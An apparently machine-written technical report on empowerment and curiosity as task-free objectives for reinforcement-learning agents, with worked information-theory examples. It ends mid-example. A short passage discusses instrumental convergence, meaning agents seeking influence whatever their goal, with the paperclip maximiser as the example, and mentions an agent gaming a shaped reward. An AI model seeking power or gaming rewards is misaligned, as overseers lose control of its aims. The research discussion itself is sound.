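# Empowerment and Curiosity as General Self-Improvement Objectives for Agents

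## Background: agents, world models and information

Empowerment and curiosity are two objectives that researchers have proposed for an artificial agent with no task to perform. Empowerment rewards the agent for being in a position to influence its future. Curiosity rewards it for meeting events that it predicts badly, or for getting better at predicting them. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an agent for its prediction error in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) recounts that his second paper that year replaced the error with the improvement in prediction. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Much of the interest in both comes from the hope that they can serve as self-improvement objectives, meaning that an agent that pursued either one would become more capable at tasks nobody has yet specified.

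### The agent and its environment

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores for the results. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop. The agent keeps an internal state that summarises what it has observed, and a rule called a policy uses that state to choose an action. The environment responds with a new observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state. Researchers often simplify this by assuming that the agent observes the whole state of the environment and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. They call this simplified model a Markov decision process. Real agents seldom observe the whole state. A robot in a maze, for example, sees only what is in front of it, and it could see the same view of a door from many different places.

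The taxi problem, a standard exercise, shows the parts at a small scale. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) also uses it. A taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid with four marked stops. A passenger waits at one of the stops, or sits in the taxi, and wants to reach one of the four. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The six actions are the four moves, picking up and dropping off. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction.

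A reward is a number that scores a step, and the agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which makes the shorter route better. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ at 0.95 in effect looks about 20 steps ahead. An agent that discounts steeply gains little from preparing for the future, so the choice of γ matters a good deal for any drive whose benefits come late.

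Now suppose the taxi receives zero reward at every step. Every policy then earns the same total, so a learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. Many practical tasks come close to this. They have what Murphy calls sparse reward, which is zero for almost all states and actions, and an agent that acts at random may take a very long time to reach its first success. Designers can add hints, but these can go wrong. A football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Sometimes the designer does not yet know the task and wants an agent that is ready for whatever task comes up. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that organisms have no designer to write their reward function, so evolution must have produced some preferences of their own.

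In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a Markov decision process without a reward function. This leaves states, actions and transition probabilities, so any objective for the agent has to be defined in terms of these.

### Intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience, without reference to an outside task. Belikov also requires that the computation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, which excludes hidden properties of the environment. An extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent and expresses what a supervisor or employer wants done. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weighted sum of the two as a common arrangement. This report concerns the harder case, in which the agent has only an intrinsic reward.

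*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) compares two students with the same mathematics homework. Only the student who does it out of interest, rather than for the grade, is intrinsically motivated. An extrinsic motive can still arise inside the agent, as hunger does in an animal. The survey classes the search for food as extrinsically motivated because the animal acts to meet a need.

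Murphy divides intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based rewards, which an agent gets for learning about its environment, and competence-based rewards, which it gets for reaching new goals or mastering skills. Curiosity belongs to the first family, and Murphy puts empowerment in the second. A curiosity reward usually shrinks with familiarity, because the agent gets no reward for an event it has learned to predict. Belikov notes that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions. In an unchanging environment, learning therefore changes the agent's estimate of a state's empowerment but not the true value.

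### World models

That estimate usually depends on a world model, the agent's learned predictor of what follows from a state and an action. People use the term loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, lists uses ranging from video predictors to implicit predictive structures inside large policies, then adopts a narrower definition in which the model predicts what comes next from the current state and an action. The action matters because even a realistic prediction is of little help in choosing what to do if it would be the same whatever the agent did. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also defines the term by function rather than architecture, so a simulator, a neural network or a mixture of the two can qualify.

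For the taxi, a world model could be a table that gives the probability of every next state for each combination of the 500 states and six actions. The agent can use the table to plan, by trying out routes in the model before driving them, and to compute intrinsic rewards. If the model assigned probability q to the event that then happened, −log q measures how surprising the event was and is one common form of prediction error. Even a perfect table leaves some error, called irreducible noise, because the state doesn't determine which way the taxi will slip on its next unreliable move.

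*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. For example, an agent that wrongly believes an open door is locked underestimates how much control it has.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Both objectives borrow their measures from information theory. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable Y whose outcomes y have probabilities p(y), it is

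H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which is the average surprise, in bits. Each side of a fair coin has probability ½ and a surprise of −log₂ ½ = 1, so the entropy of a toss is 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Ten equally likely outcomes come to about 3.32 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable after someone has learned another. Take an agent that can set a switch up or down and then sees whether a lamp is on or off. The switch works three times in four: the lamp comes on for "up" and goes off for "down". The fourth time, the lamp does the opposite. Someone who knows the setting S is therefore in the position of a person betting on a lopsided coin, with probabilities ¾ and ¼ for the lamp L:

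H(L | S) = −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) ≈ 0.81 bits.

These 0.81 bits are also the irreducible noise in any world model of the lamp, so practice with the switch cannot bring the average surprise below 0.81 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(S; L) = H(L) − H(L | S).

If the agent chooses "up" half the time, the lamp is on half the time and H(L) is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. It is this low for a switch that works 75% of the time because a lamp with no connection to the switch would still match it 50% of the time. Mutual information is symmetric, so an observer who sees only the lamp gains the same 0.19 bits about the setting. The lowest average surprise a world model can achieve when predicting the lamp is 1 bit if it ignores the switch and 0.81 bits if it uses it, and the mutual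 information is the difference.

Mutual information does not depend on whether anyone likes the outcome. If the switch were wired backwards, so that the lamp always did the opposite, the mutual information would be one bit, the same as for a perfect switch, and the agent would only have to learn to press the other way.

Mutual information does depend on how often the agent uses each setting. An agent that always chooses "up" gets zero, because the lamp can reveal nothing about a setting that never varies. Choosing "up" nine times in ten gives 0.07 bits. An even split gives 0.19, and no other split gives more. This largest obtainable value is the channel capacity:

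C = max over p(s) of I(S; L).

The name comes from communication engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) studied how to reproduce at one point a message chosen at another. The faulty switch is a standard example in that field, and MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces it as a noisy disk drive that gets each stored bit wrong with a fixed probability. Capacity has its exact meaning over many uses. With suitable coding, a very long series of settings of this switch could carry close to 19 binary digits per hundred settings with as few errors as one likes, but there is no such guarantee for a single setting.

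Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states. An example from Jung and colleagues shows why the maximum in the formula matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses among them with equal probability, the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely takes the last action. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent could take the last action half the time and so reach each state equally often. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people, calls the maximising behaviour a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the person will do.

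### General, self-improving and convergent objectives

Discussions of these objectives often run three claims together, and much of the disagreement becomes clearer once they are apart.

An objective is general if one can define it without naming a task. Jung and colleagues call empowerment a "universal utility" because it depends only on the transition probabilities. But it is easy to define a general objective that would teach an agent nothing, such as "stand still". Generality is also a matter of degree. When Ji and colleagues run their agents in a survival game, they count only influence over the agent's inventory. Full control over its own health would include the ability to lower it, which they did not want. That choice is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of what matters in the game.

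An objective is self-improving if pursuing it makes the agent more capable at later tasks. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults explore cause and effect, predicts that an agent seeking empowerment will look for the most controllable relations and so find those most likely to be useful for a wide range of later goals. Jung and colleagues are more cautious, writing that "there are indications" that intrinsic motivation in general gives an agent abilities it can apply to a goal when needed. Researchers can test this by training an agent on the objective alone, giving it unfamiliar tasks, and comparing its performance with that of an agent trained another way.

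An objective is convergent if most goals would lead an agent to pursue it, even with no reward for doing so. For example, a taxi driver bound for almost any destination has reason to fill the tank, although a full tank does not make them a better driver. The broader thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means is called instrumental convergence. A familiar example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because it can put almost any resource to use. Murphy uses this example to show how a badly specified reward can go wrong.

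None of these properties guarantees the others. Practice may improve an agent greatly, and yet an agent with one easy errand and a steep discount has no reason to practise. A theorem that most goals favour keeping one's options open would not show that an agent trained to keep its options open learns anything useful. Nor would a successful training run show that agents with other goals would seek the same thing of their own accord. The dispute over empowerment and curiosity is about which of the three properties each of them has, and there are four main views:

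- The case for control holds that an agent without a task should seek states from which its actions can make the most difference to what follows.
- The case for better prediction holds that it should seek experience that its world model predicts badly, or experience that improves the model.
- The one-drive view holds that control and curiosity are two descriptions of a single drive, so that an agent pursuing either will end up with both.
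- The instrumental view holds that influence and knowledge are means to almost any goal, so that capable agents would seek them whether or not anyone rewarded them for it.

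## The case for control: empowerment

Designers usually specify an adaptive system's preferences with a utility function, a rule that scores situations, and write a new one for each system and task. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv asked in *Empowerment* whether nature uses a more general rule. Evolution shapes what a species seeks and avoids, but much of its feedback comes from deaths in finite, often small populations. The researchers doubted that this feedback was enough to prepare an animal for the situations it might meet.

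They hypothesized that a local and universal utility function exists and helps individuals survive. Local means that an animal could work it out from what it senses and does, without a very long history or knowledge of the whole world. Universal means that the same function would apply to all species, whatever their bodies are like. An animal with such a function would get useful feedback long before it died or reproduced, and this would also speed up evolution.

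They looked for the function in three quantities: the sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer, so it has more chances to move elsewhere and reproduce. A chimpanzee of high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Each quantity matters only to a particular kind of agent, but having more of it gives that agent more options. Players of the board game Othello had already used a similar idea when they began to judge positions by mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summed up the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open" in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year.

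An agent may have fewer options than available actions, because several actions can have the same result. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are one option if all that matters is which page is open, and two if the feeling of the moving hand also counts. Klyubin and colleagues treat two actions as different only if the agent's own sensors can detect a difference in their results. If a neurosurgeon can see that a patient makes a particular neuron fire at will, but the patient never perceives any effect of this, even indirectly, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

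### The n-step formula

Suppose the world is in state r and the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from that sequence to the sensor reading that follows:

E_n(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | r).

A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last one. The value is zero if the agent perceives the same thing whatever it does. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings, so an agent that can only tell light from dark has at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many actions it can take.

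*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) distinguishes the probing sequences in the formula, which only score a state, from the action that the agent takes. At each step, an agent driven by empowerment uses probing sequences to work out the empowerment of each state its next action could lead to, then takes the action that leads to the highest value. It therefore moves to states where it has options, but the rule doesn't require it to use them.

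The formula uses capacity rather than plain mutual information partly because, as the agent with 100 actions illustrated, equal probabilities give too much weight to results that many actions share. Jung and colleagues use a second example to show that this gets worse as the horizon grows. It has two actions and three states, one of which is a trap with no exit. In one of the other states, the two actions lead to different places, so both measures give 1 bit over one step. Over five steps the agent has 32 action sequences, many of which end in the trap. If all 32 are equally likely, the mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits. The capacity stays at 1 bit because the maximisation gives more weight to sequences with distinct results.

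Capacity also has a direction, which mutual information lacks. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad creates mutual information between the umbrella and the rain, but doesn't influence the weather. The capacity calculation assumes that the agent can choose its actions independently of what it has just observed. Someone who took the umbrella on days chosen by a coin toss would find no connection with the rain. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) expresses this in terms of interventions. Empowerment depends on the probability of each sensor reading when the action is set from outside. Records of past behaviour give that probability only if no common cause affects both the action and the reading.

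### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(Sₙ). The entropy of N possible results is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all N are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by choosing suitable probabilities for its sequences. Its empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach.

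An agent on an endless grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It can choose from 25 two-step sequences, but these lead to only 13 different cells. Five of the sequences bring it back to its starting cell, while only one takes it two cells north. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) proves that the best probability for a sequence is inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same place. "North, north" therefore gets a probability of 1/13, and each of the five sequences that return to the start gets 1/65. The agent is then equally likely to end in any of the 13 cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. If it used all 25 sequences equally often, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits.

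### The original experiments

Klyubin and colleagues used this grid for their first experiment. An agent with n steps can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. With five steps, it can reach 61 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then put a box in one cell. When the agent could not move the box, the box blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell as low as 5.86 bits, or about 58 cells. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent could still reach only 61 cells, but it could now produce about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's.

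The effect of the movable box depended on the sensor. If the sensor reported only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. With the fixed box, empowerment was the same for either sensor, because the position of a box that never moves adds no information.

The other experiment used a maze of 10 × 10 cells. Over ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits (about 23 reachable cells) in the worst cell to 6.41 bits (about 85) in the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the two measures would diverge if a predator entered the maze. Once the predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same result and empowerment is zero, so cells near the predator would lose empowerment even if they were close to everywhere else.

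These experiments illustrate the idea more than they test it, because nobody gave the agent a task or compared it with another agent, and in worlds this simple the measure reduces to counting cells. They show that the same formula, which doesn't mention boxes, makes a movable box attractive and a fixed one unattractive. They also show that the designer still strongly influences the agent's behavior by choosing its sensor, since an agent that cannot perceive the box has no reason to go near it.

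An agent can also gain empowerment by changing its body instead of its position. Klyubin and colleagues tested this on a grid with a source at the centre that emitted a signal whose strength fell with the square of the distance. At each of four steps, the agent could stay put or move one cell. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around it and output which point had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the layout of these points and kept the layouts that gave the highest empowerment.

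The best sensors gave 4.32 bits, the most that a sensor with 20 possible readings can carry, both at the source and ten cells to one side of it. From these readings, the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. At a point 20 cells across and 20 cells up, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, and the agent could tell only the direction of the source. When the researchers fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings and evolved the agent's moves instead, four different moves were enough for the full 4 bits near the source. Farther out, the agent could not reach the other side of the source in four steps. Its empowerment there was 2.81 bits, and a small penalty for each extra move reduced the set of moves to two or three.

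The evolved bodies fitted their surroundings, but they were not selected for usefulness in the ordinary sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in complete darkness. If having a sensor carries some disadvantage, selection for empowerment would remove the animal's eyes. If the animal could produce a flash of light and see it, the same selection would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash helped the animal.

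### From a measure to a motive

Salge and colleagues illustrate the wider argument with everyday preferences. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working out how it would affect the rest of their lives. Most would also rather be healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues suggest that these are all preferences for being prepared, and that empowerment measures this preparedness.

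They turn the suggestion into separate hypotheses about organisms and machines. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. An animal would need only some habit or feeling that leads to similar behaviour, and would not have to calculate a channel capacity. A related evolutionary hypothesis holds that adaptation tends to raise the empowerment of the organisms it produces, as in the experiments with sensors and moves.

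According to the AI hypothesis, empowerment gives a machine a motive that does not depend on any task but still produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. The hope for a self-improvement objective rests on this claim. Salge and colleagues say that the work so far is not conclusive for any of the hypotheses, which may be worded too generally to test by experiment until someone applies them to a particular case. They also note that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state a user wants if that state is not one of high empowerment. The motive would therefore suit a robot poorly if its job was to lock itself in a cupboard.

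The corkscrew example is also weaker evidence than it seems. People value the corkscrew because they expect to want wine, whereas the formula counts every distinguishable result equally. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits offers its holder 10,000 settings, or 13.3 bits, far more than the movable box, but few people would choose to spend their free time near one. The phrase "all else being equal" covers such cases, but an agent whose only objective is empowerment has no other goal to weigh against the lock.

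### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Counting states works only when each sequence has a single result. In a noisy world the possible results of different actions overlap, and the agent has to find the probabilities that make its actions easiest to tell apart. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It treats every sequence of actions as if it were one action and works as follows:

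1. Give every action the same weight.
2. Work out the probability p(s) of each outcome s under the current weights.
3. Give each action a the score d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average.
4. Multiply each action's weight by 2 to the power of its score, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The mutual information at any stage is the weighted average of the actions' scores. The process stops when this average hardly changes from one round to the next.

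Suppose an agent has three actions and two possible outcomes, x and y. One action always gives x, one always gives y, and the third gives either with equal probability. With equal weights on the actions, each outcome has a probability of ½. The two reliable actions each score log₂(1 / ½) = 1. The random action scores 0 because its outcome probabilities match the average. The mutual information is therefore ⅓ + ⅓ + 0, or 0.667 bits. In step 4, the weights of the reliable actions double and the weight of the random one stays the same. After rescaling, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

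| Round | Always x | Always y | Random | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The scores stay at 1, 1 and 0, so the random action's weight relative to the others halves each round. After k rounds the information is 2 / (2 + 2⁻ᵏ) bits, which tends to 1. The agent's empowerment is the same as without the random action, because that action adds variety to what happens but gives the agent no extra control over it.

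Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for the states of the taxi problem, in which moves are unreliable. The values ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to between 5 and 16 distinguishable outcomes. Empowerment was high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose at the stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the taxi, at the destination, because the taxi could pick up or drop off the passenger there. A driver who had been told the task would head for the same places. This match is partly due to how the state was defined, since the passenger's position is one of the few things it includes.

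### States, context and noise

Jung and colleagues measured the agent's influence over the next state instead of over a sensor reading, and most later work does the same. The two measures are equal if the agent observes the whole state. Otherwise, the state-based measure includes control that the agent cannot perceive, such as the patient's control over the neuron.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows before it acts. Suppose a switch controls a lamp perfectly, but the wiring is reversed half the time. An agent that cannot tell which way the wiring runs has no influence it can rely on, so its empowerment is zero. If it can see the wiring, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that, on average, empowerment with some knowledge of the current situation is at least as high as with none and at most as high as with full knowledge. An agent can therefore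 become more empowered by learning to recognise its situation, even if nothing in the world changes.

Continuous worlds need one more adjustment. If a robot arm can stop at any angle and nothing is random, every action has a distinct result, so every state gets the maximum score. To avoid this, Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to the results, which amounts to assuming that the agent cannot see or move with perfect precision. The amount of noise determines how different two results must be to count as distinct.

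### Reacting along the way

In the original formula, the agent chooses all n actions before taking the first, so it cannot respond to anything that happens in between. Engineers call such a sequence open-loop. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react, known as closed-loop control, would make little difference in most cases and require far more computation.

The difference can be large, however. Suppose the wiring of the lamp changes at random after the agent has started, and the agent sees the new wiring just before it presses the switch. No fixed sequence of actions changes the chance that the lamp ends up on, so open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that looks at the wiring first can turn the lamp on or off as it likes, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

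Tiomkin and colleagues argue that open-loop empowerment is most misleading where noise can push an agent into an irreversible outcome. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, nearly every fixed sequence of steps ends in a fall, but a walker who corrects each step may cross safely. Their closed-loop version, process empowerment, measures how much difference the agent can make by choosing among whole policies. When actions fully determine the path, the two versions give the same value. In simulations of a windy bridge, a hallway with obstacles and a race against an occasional opponent, they found process empowerment more robust. These were all small worlds with discrete states, and the extension to continuous states is still to come.

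Feedback creates a difficulty of its own, because information now flows from the world to the actions as well as from the actions to the world. Picture an agent that watches a lamp flicker at random and presses a disconnected button whenever the lamp has just been on. Its record of presses would match the record of the lamp closely, so the mutual information between them would be high, but the agent would have no influence at all. Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, dealt with feedback by using directed information, which counts only what flows from actions to later readings:

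I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₁, …, S_{t−1}), summed over the steps t.

Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far add to a prediction of the next reading, given all the earlier readings. The agent with the disconnected button gets zero because its presses do not help predict the lamp's next state. The agent that checks the wiring gets 1 bit because, once the wiring is known, its action determines whether the lamp comes on.

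### A bound for larger worlds

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 9.8 million of ten. According to Mohamed and Rezende, the computation in each round of Blahut-Arimoto scales with the number of sequences multiplied by the square of the number of states. An agent that sees the world as a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 121 digits. The algorithm also needs the probability of every result of every sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have.

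Mohamed and Rezende avoid both problems by estimating a lower limit on the mutual information. Let A be the whole sequence of actions and S′ the final state, with the starting state fixed throughout. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the uncertainty about the sequence that disappears when an observer sees the final state:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) = H(A) + E[log p(a | s′)],

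where E stands for the average over sequences and the states they lead to. The agent chooses the probabilities of its sequences, so it can calculate H(A). The hard part is p(a | s′), the probability that sequence a was the one that led to s′. Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a guess, q(a | s′), which a neural network produces.

A wrong guess can only lower the result. The average of log p(a | s′) minus log q(a | s′) is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. It follows that

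I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log q(a | s′)],

with equality when the guesses are exactly right.

In the example with three actions, equal weights give an H(A) of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. After seeing x, the correct probabilities are ⅔ for "always x" and ⅓ for the random action, and with these the bound equals the true value of 0.667 bits. A cruder guess of ½ for each lowers the bound to 0.585 bits. A guesser that has learned nothing and puts ⅓ on every action gives a bound of zero.

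Training alternates between two steps. First, the agent tries action sequences from a state, and the network learns to infer from the final state which sequence the agent used. Then the agent shifts probability towards sequences that the network identifies easily. Neither step requires the agent to know the probability of each outcome, because it can average over the outcomes it observed. However, the estimate of empowerment depends on how well the network identifies sequences, so a state may seem to offer little control only because the network has had too little training there.

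Mohamed and Rezende checked their method against exact empowerment values in rooms of up to 400 states, with a horizon of five steps. The bound, computed from images, was highest in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room layout the correlation between the two was 1.00. They then tested the method in worlds too large for exact calculation. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall that kept the lava out of its corridor. In another simulation, it learned to escape a predator. It had no reward for survival in either case. Lava and predators reduced the number of futures it could reach, so avoiding them raised its empowerment.

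### Potential and effective empowerment

All the versions so far concern what an agent could do from a state. Capdepuy also considered how much influence a particular way of behaving actually has. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call these potential and effective empowerment, respectively.

They define both in terms of skills. A skill is a learned behaviour that reacts to what the agent sees, and a code z selects which skill the agent uses. A policy π(a | s, z) contains the whole set, since it gives the probability of each action for every state and code. If the agent starts in state s and picks its code at random, its effective empowerment is the mutual information between the code Z and a later state S₊:

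E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s).

The time of the later state is random, and the discount factor γ determines how far ahead it tends to be. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve from the same state:

E_pot(s) = max over π of E_eff(π, s).

Potential empowerment therefore depends only on the state, while effective empowerment also depends on the agent's skills. If a beginner and an expert at the top of a ski slope have similar bodies and the same equipment, they have the same potential empowerment, because the beginner could in principle learn everything the expert can do. However, the expert has much higher effective empowerment.

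Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, point out that many methods meant to estimate empowerment measure the influence of the agent's current policy. This is a lower bound on the agent's potential influence and can be far below it. They also note that with a fixed number of skills, K, neither quantity can exceed log₂ K, and that in a deterministic, continuous world an agent can come close to this limit with skills whose paths barely differ. They therefore add noise to the actions, much as Jung and colleagues added noise to the outcomes.

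### Why skill learning does not seek empowered states

The most widely used descendants of empowerment are methods that learn skills by raising mutual information. Variational Intrinsic Control, by Karol Gregor and colleagues, was one of the first. DIAYN, by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, takes its name from the phrase "Diversity Is All You Need". In DIAYN the agent draws a code at random and acts on it for a while. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the code. The agent receives the reward

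log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With eight equally likely codes, the reward is zero if the discriminator has no idea and 3 bits if it is certain. The agent learns to make each code lead to states that the others do not reach, which in turn makes the discriminator's work easier. On average this reward is the same kind of bound that Mohamed and Rezende used, with the code in place of the sequence of actions.

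The reward raises effective empowerment because it depends on how clearly the agent's present skills differ in their results. It doesn't account for how many options the agent has left when a skill ends. For example, an agent might be in a hall with four one-way doors, each leading to a sealed room. It can go through any door or stay, so the hall has a potential empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. An agent with five skills can get the full 2.32 bits by learning one skill for each door and one for staying. Four of those skills end in a room where potential empowerment is zero, but this doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

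An agent rewarded for the potential empowerment of the states it occupies would stay in the hall and leave every door shut. Ji, Levine and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The skills with the highest effective empowerment take the agent down the hill in different directions, while a policy for seeking potential empowerment takes it to the top and keeps it there.

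Skill-learning methods also tend to search for the best set of skills from a given starting state, without searching for a state that would allow a better set. Ji, Levine and colleagues observe that some skill-learning papers use the word "empowerment" although their methods optimise only effective empowerment. To seek potential empowerment, an agent needs a separate policy whose reward in each state is the highest mutual information that skills could achieve from there. The learned skills can help estimate this reward, since a state from which many skills lead to clearly different futures must have high potential empowerment. If the learned skills do not lead to clearly different futures, the state may offer little control, or the agent may not yet have learned to use it.

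The added layer requires much more computation because the agent must estimate the best possible skills for many starting states, not just one. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) presents an algorithm meant to make empowerment practical in larger worlds. The two kinds of learning also depend on each other. A hiker who knows how to reach the summit but has never learned any of the paths down has high potential empowerment there but very little effective empowerment.

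## The case for better prediction: curiosity

An agent can work out which states give it influence only if it can predict what its actions will do. Schmidhuber (2010) points out in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that research on empowerment usually starts from a world model that the agent has been given or has already learned. Supporters of curiosity argue that an agent without a task should spend its time improving the model, because it will need good predictions to plan for any later task.

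Schmidhuber gives the example of a baby that is neither hungry nor too hot. It moves its eyes, fingers and tongue and learns what it sees and feels as a result. This knowledge later helps it get food or escape the heat. The baby soon loses interest in things it understands well, and also in things it cannot make sense of at all. The first kind of boredom is easy to build into a machine, but most of the difficulty since 1991 has come from building in the second.

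### A world model and a separate reward learner

A curious agent of this kind has a world model, a learning algorithm that keeps reducing the model's errors, an intrinsic reward that depends on the model's performance, and a reward learner that chooses the actions. The reward learner's job is to find experience that the model can learn from. Because the reward is a number, any ordinary reinforcement learning method can serve as the reward learner, including the one the agent would use for an outside task.

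Schmidhuber illustrates the arrangement with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that the model can learn easily, and every blue box contains white noise. The reward learner only has to discover the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. It can learn this policy without predicting the pattern inside, because opening red boxes has led to learning before. Because it maximises its total future reward, it would also walk down a dull corridor to reach a room with more red boxes.

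A curiosity reward shrinks with familiarity. The reward learner has to predict this decline or detect it quickly, and standard methods are not guaranteed to find the best policy when the reward changes in this way.

### Rewarding the error, or its fall

The simplest curiosity reward is the raw prediction error, the distance between the state the model predicted and the state that followed:

r_t = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖.

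This reward was supposed to produce boredom automatically. When the model predicts an event wrongly, the agent earns a reward and learns to make the event happen again. Each repetition gives the model another example, so the error falls, the reward falls with it, and the agent moves on to something it still predicts badly.

This reasoning assumes that experience can correct any prediction error. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains that in a partly random world the agent concentrates on the random part, because its model keeps making mistakes there. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. If a maze contains a television showing only static, no model can predict the next frame, so the agent stays in front of the screen and never explores the rest of the maze. A pattern too complicated for the model has the same effect as randomness.

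Empowerment would not attract an agent to random inputs, because channel capacity leaves out variation that the agent doesn't control. Schmidhuber suspected in 2010 that empowerment might have this problem too, but an agent that maximizes it is more likely to get stuck on the combination lock.

Schmidhuber wanted to avoid two kinds of wasted training: on parts of the world that the model already knows, and on parts where it has little prospect of improving. Raw prediction error avoids only the first. His solution was to reward improvement. In its plainest form this reward, learning progress, is

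r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t | θ_{t+1}),

where e is the prediction error, θ_t is the model before it learns from the latest transition, and θ_{t+1} is the model afterwards.

Suppose an agent can either press a key whose effect it doesn't yet know or toss a coin. The error of the agent's model for the key starts at 1 and halves with each press. The model gives heads a probability of ½, so its error for the coin is 0.5 whichever side comes up.

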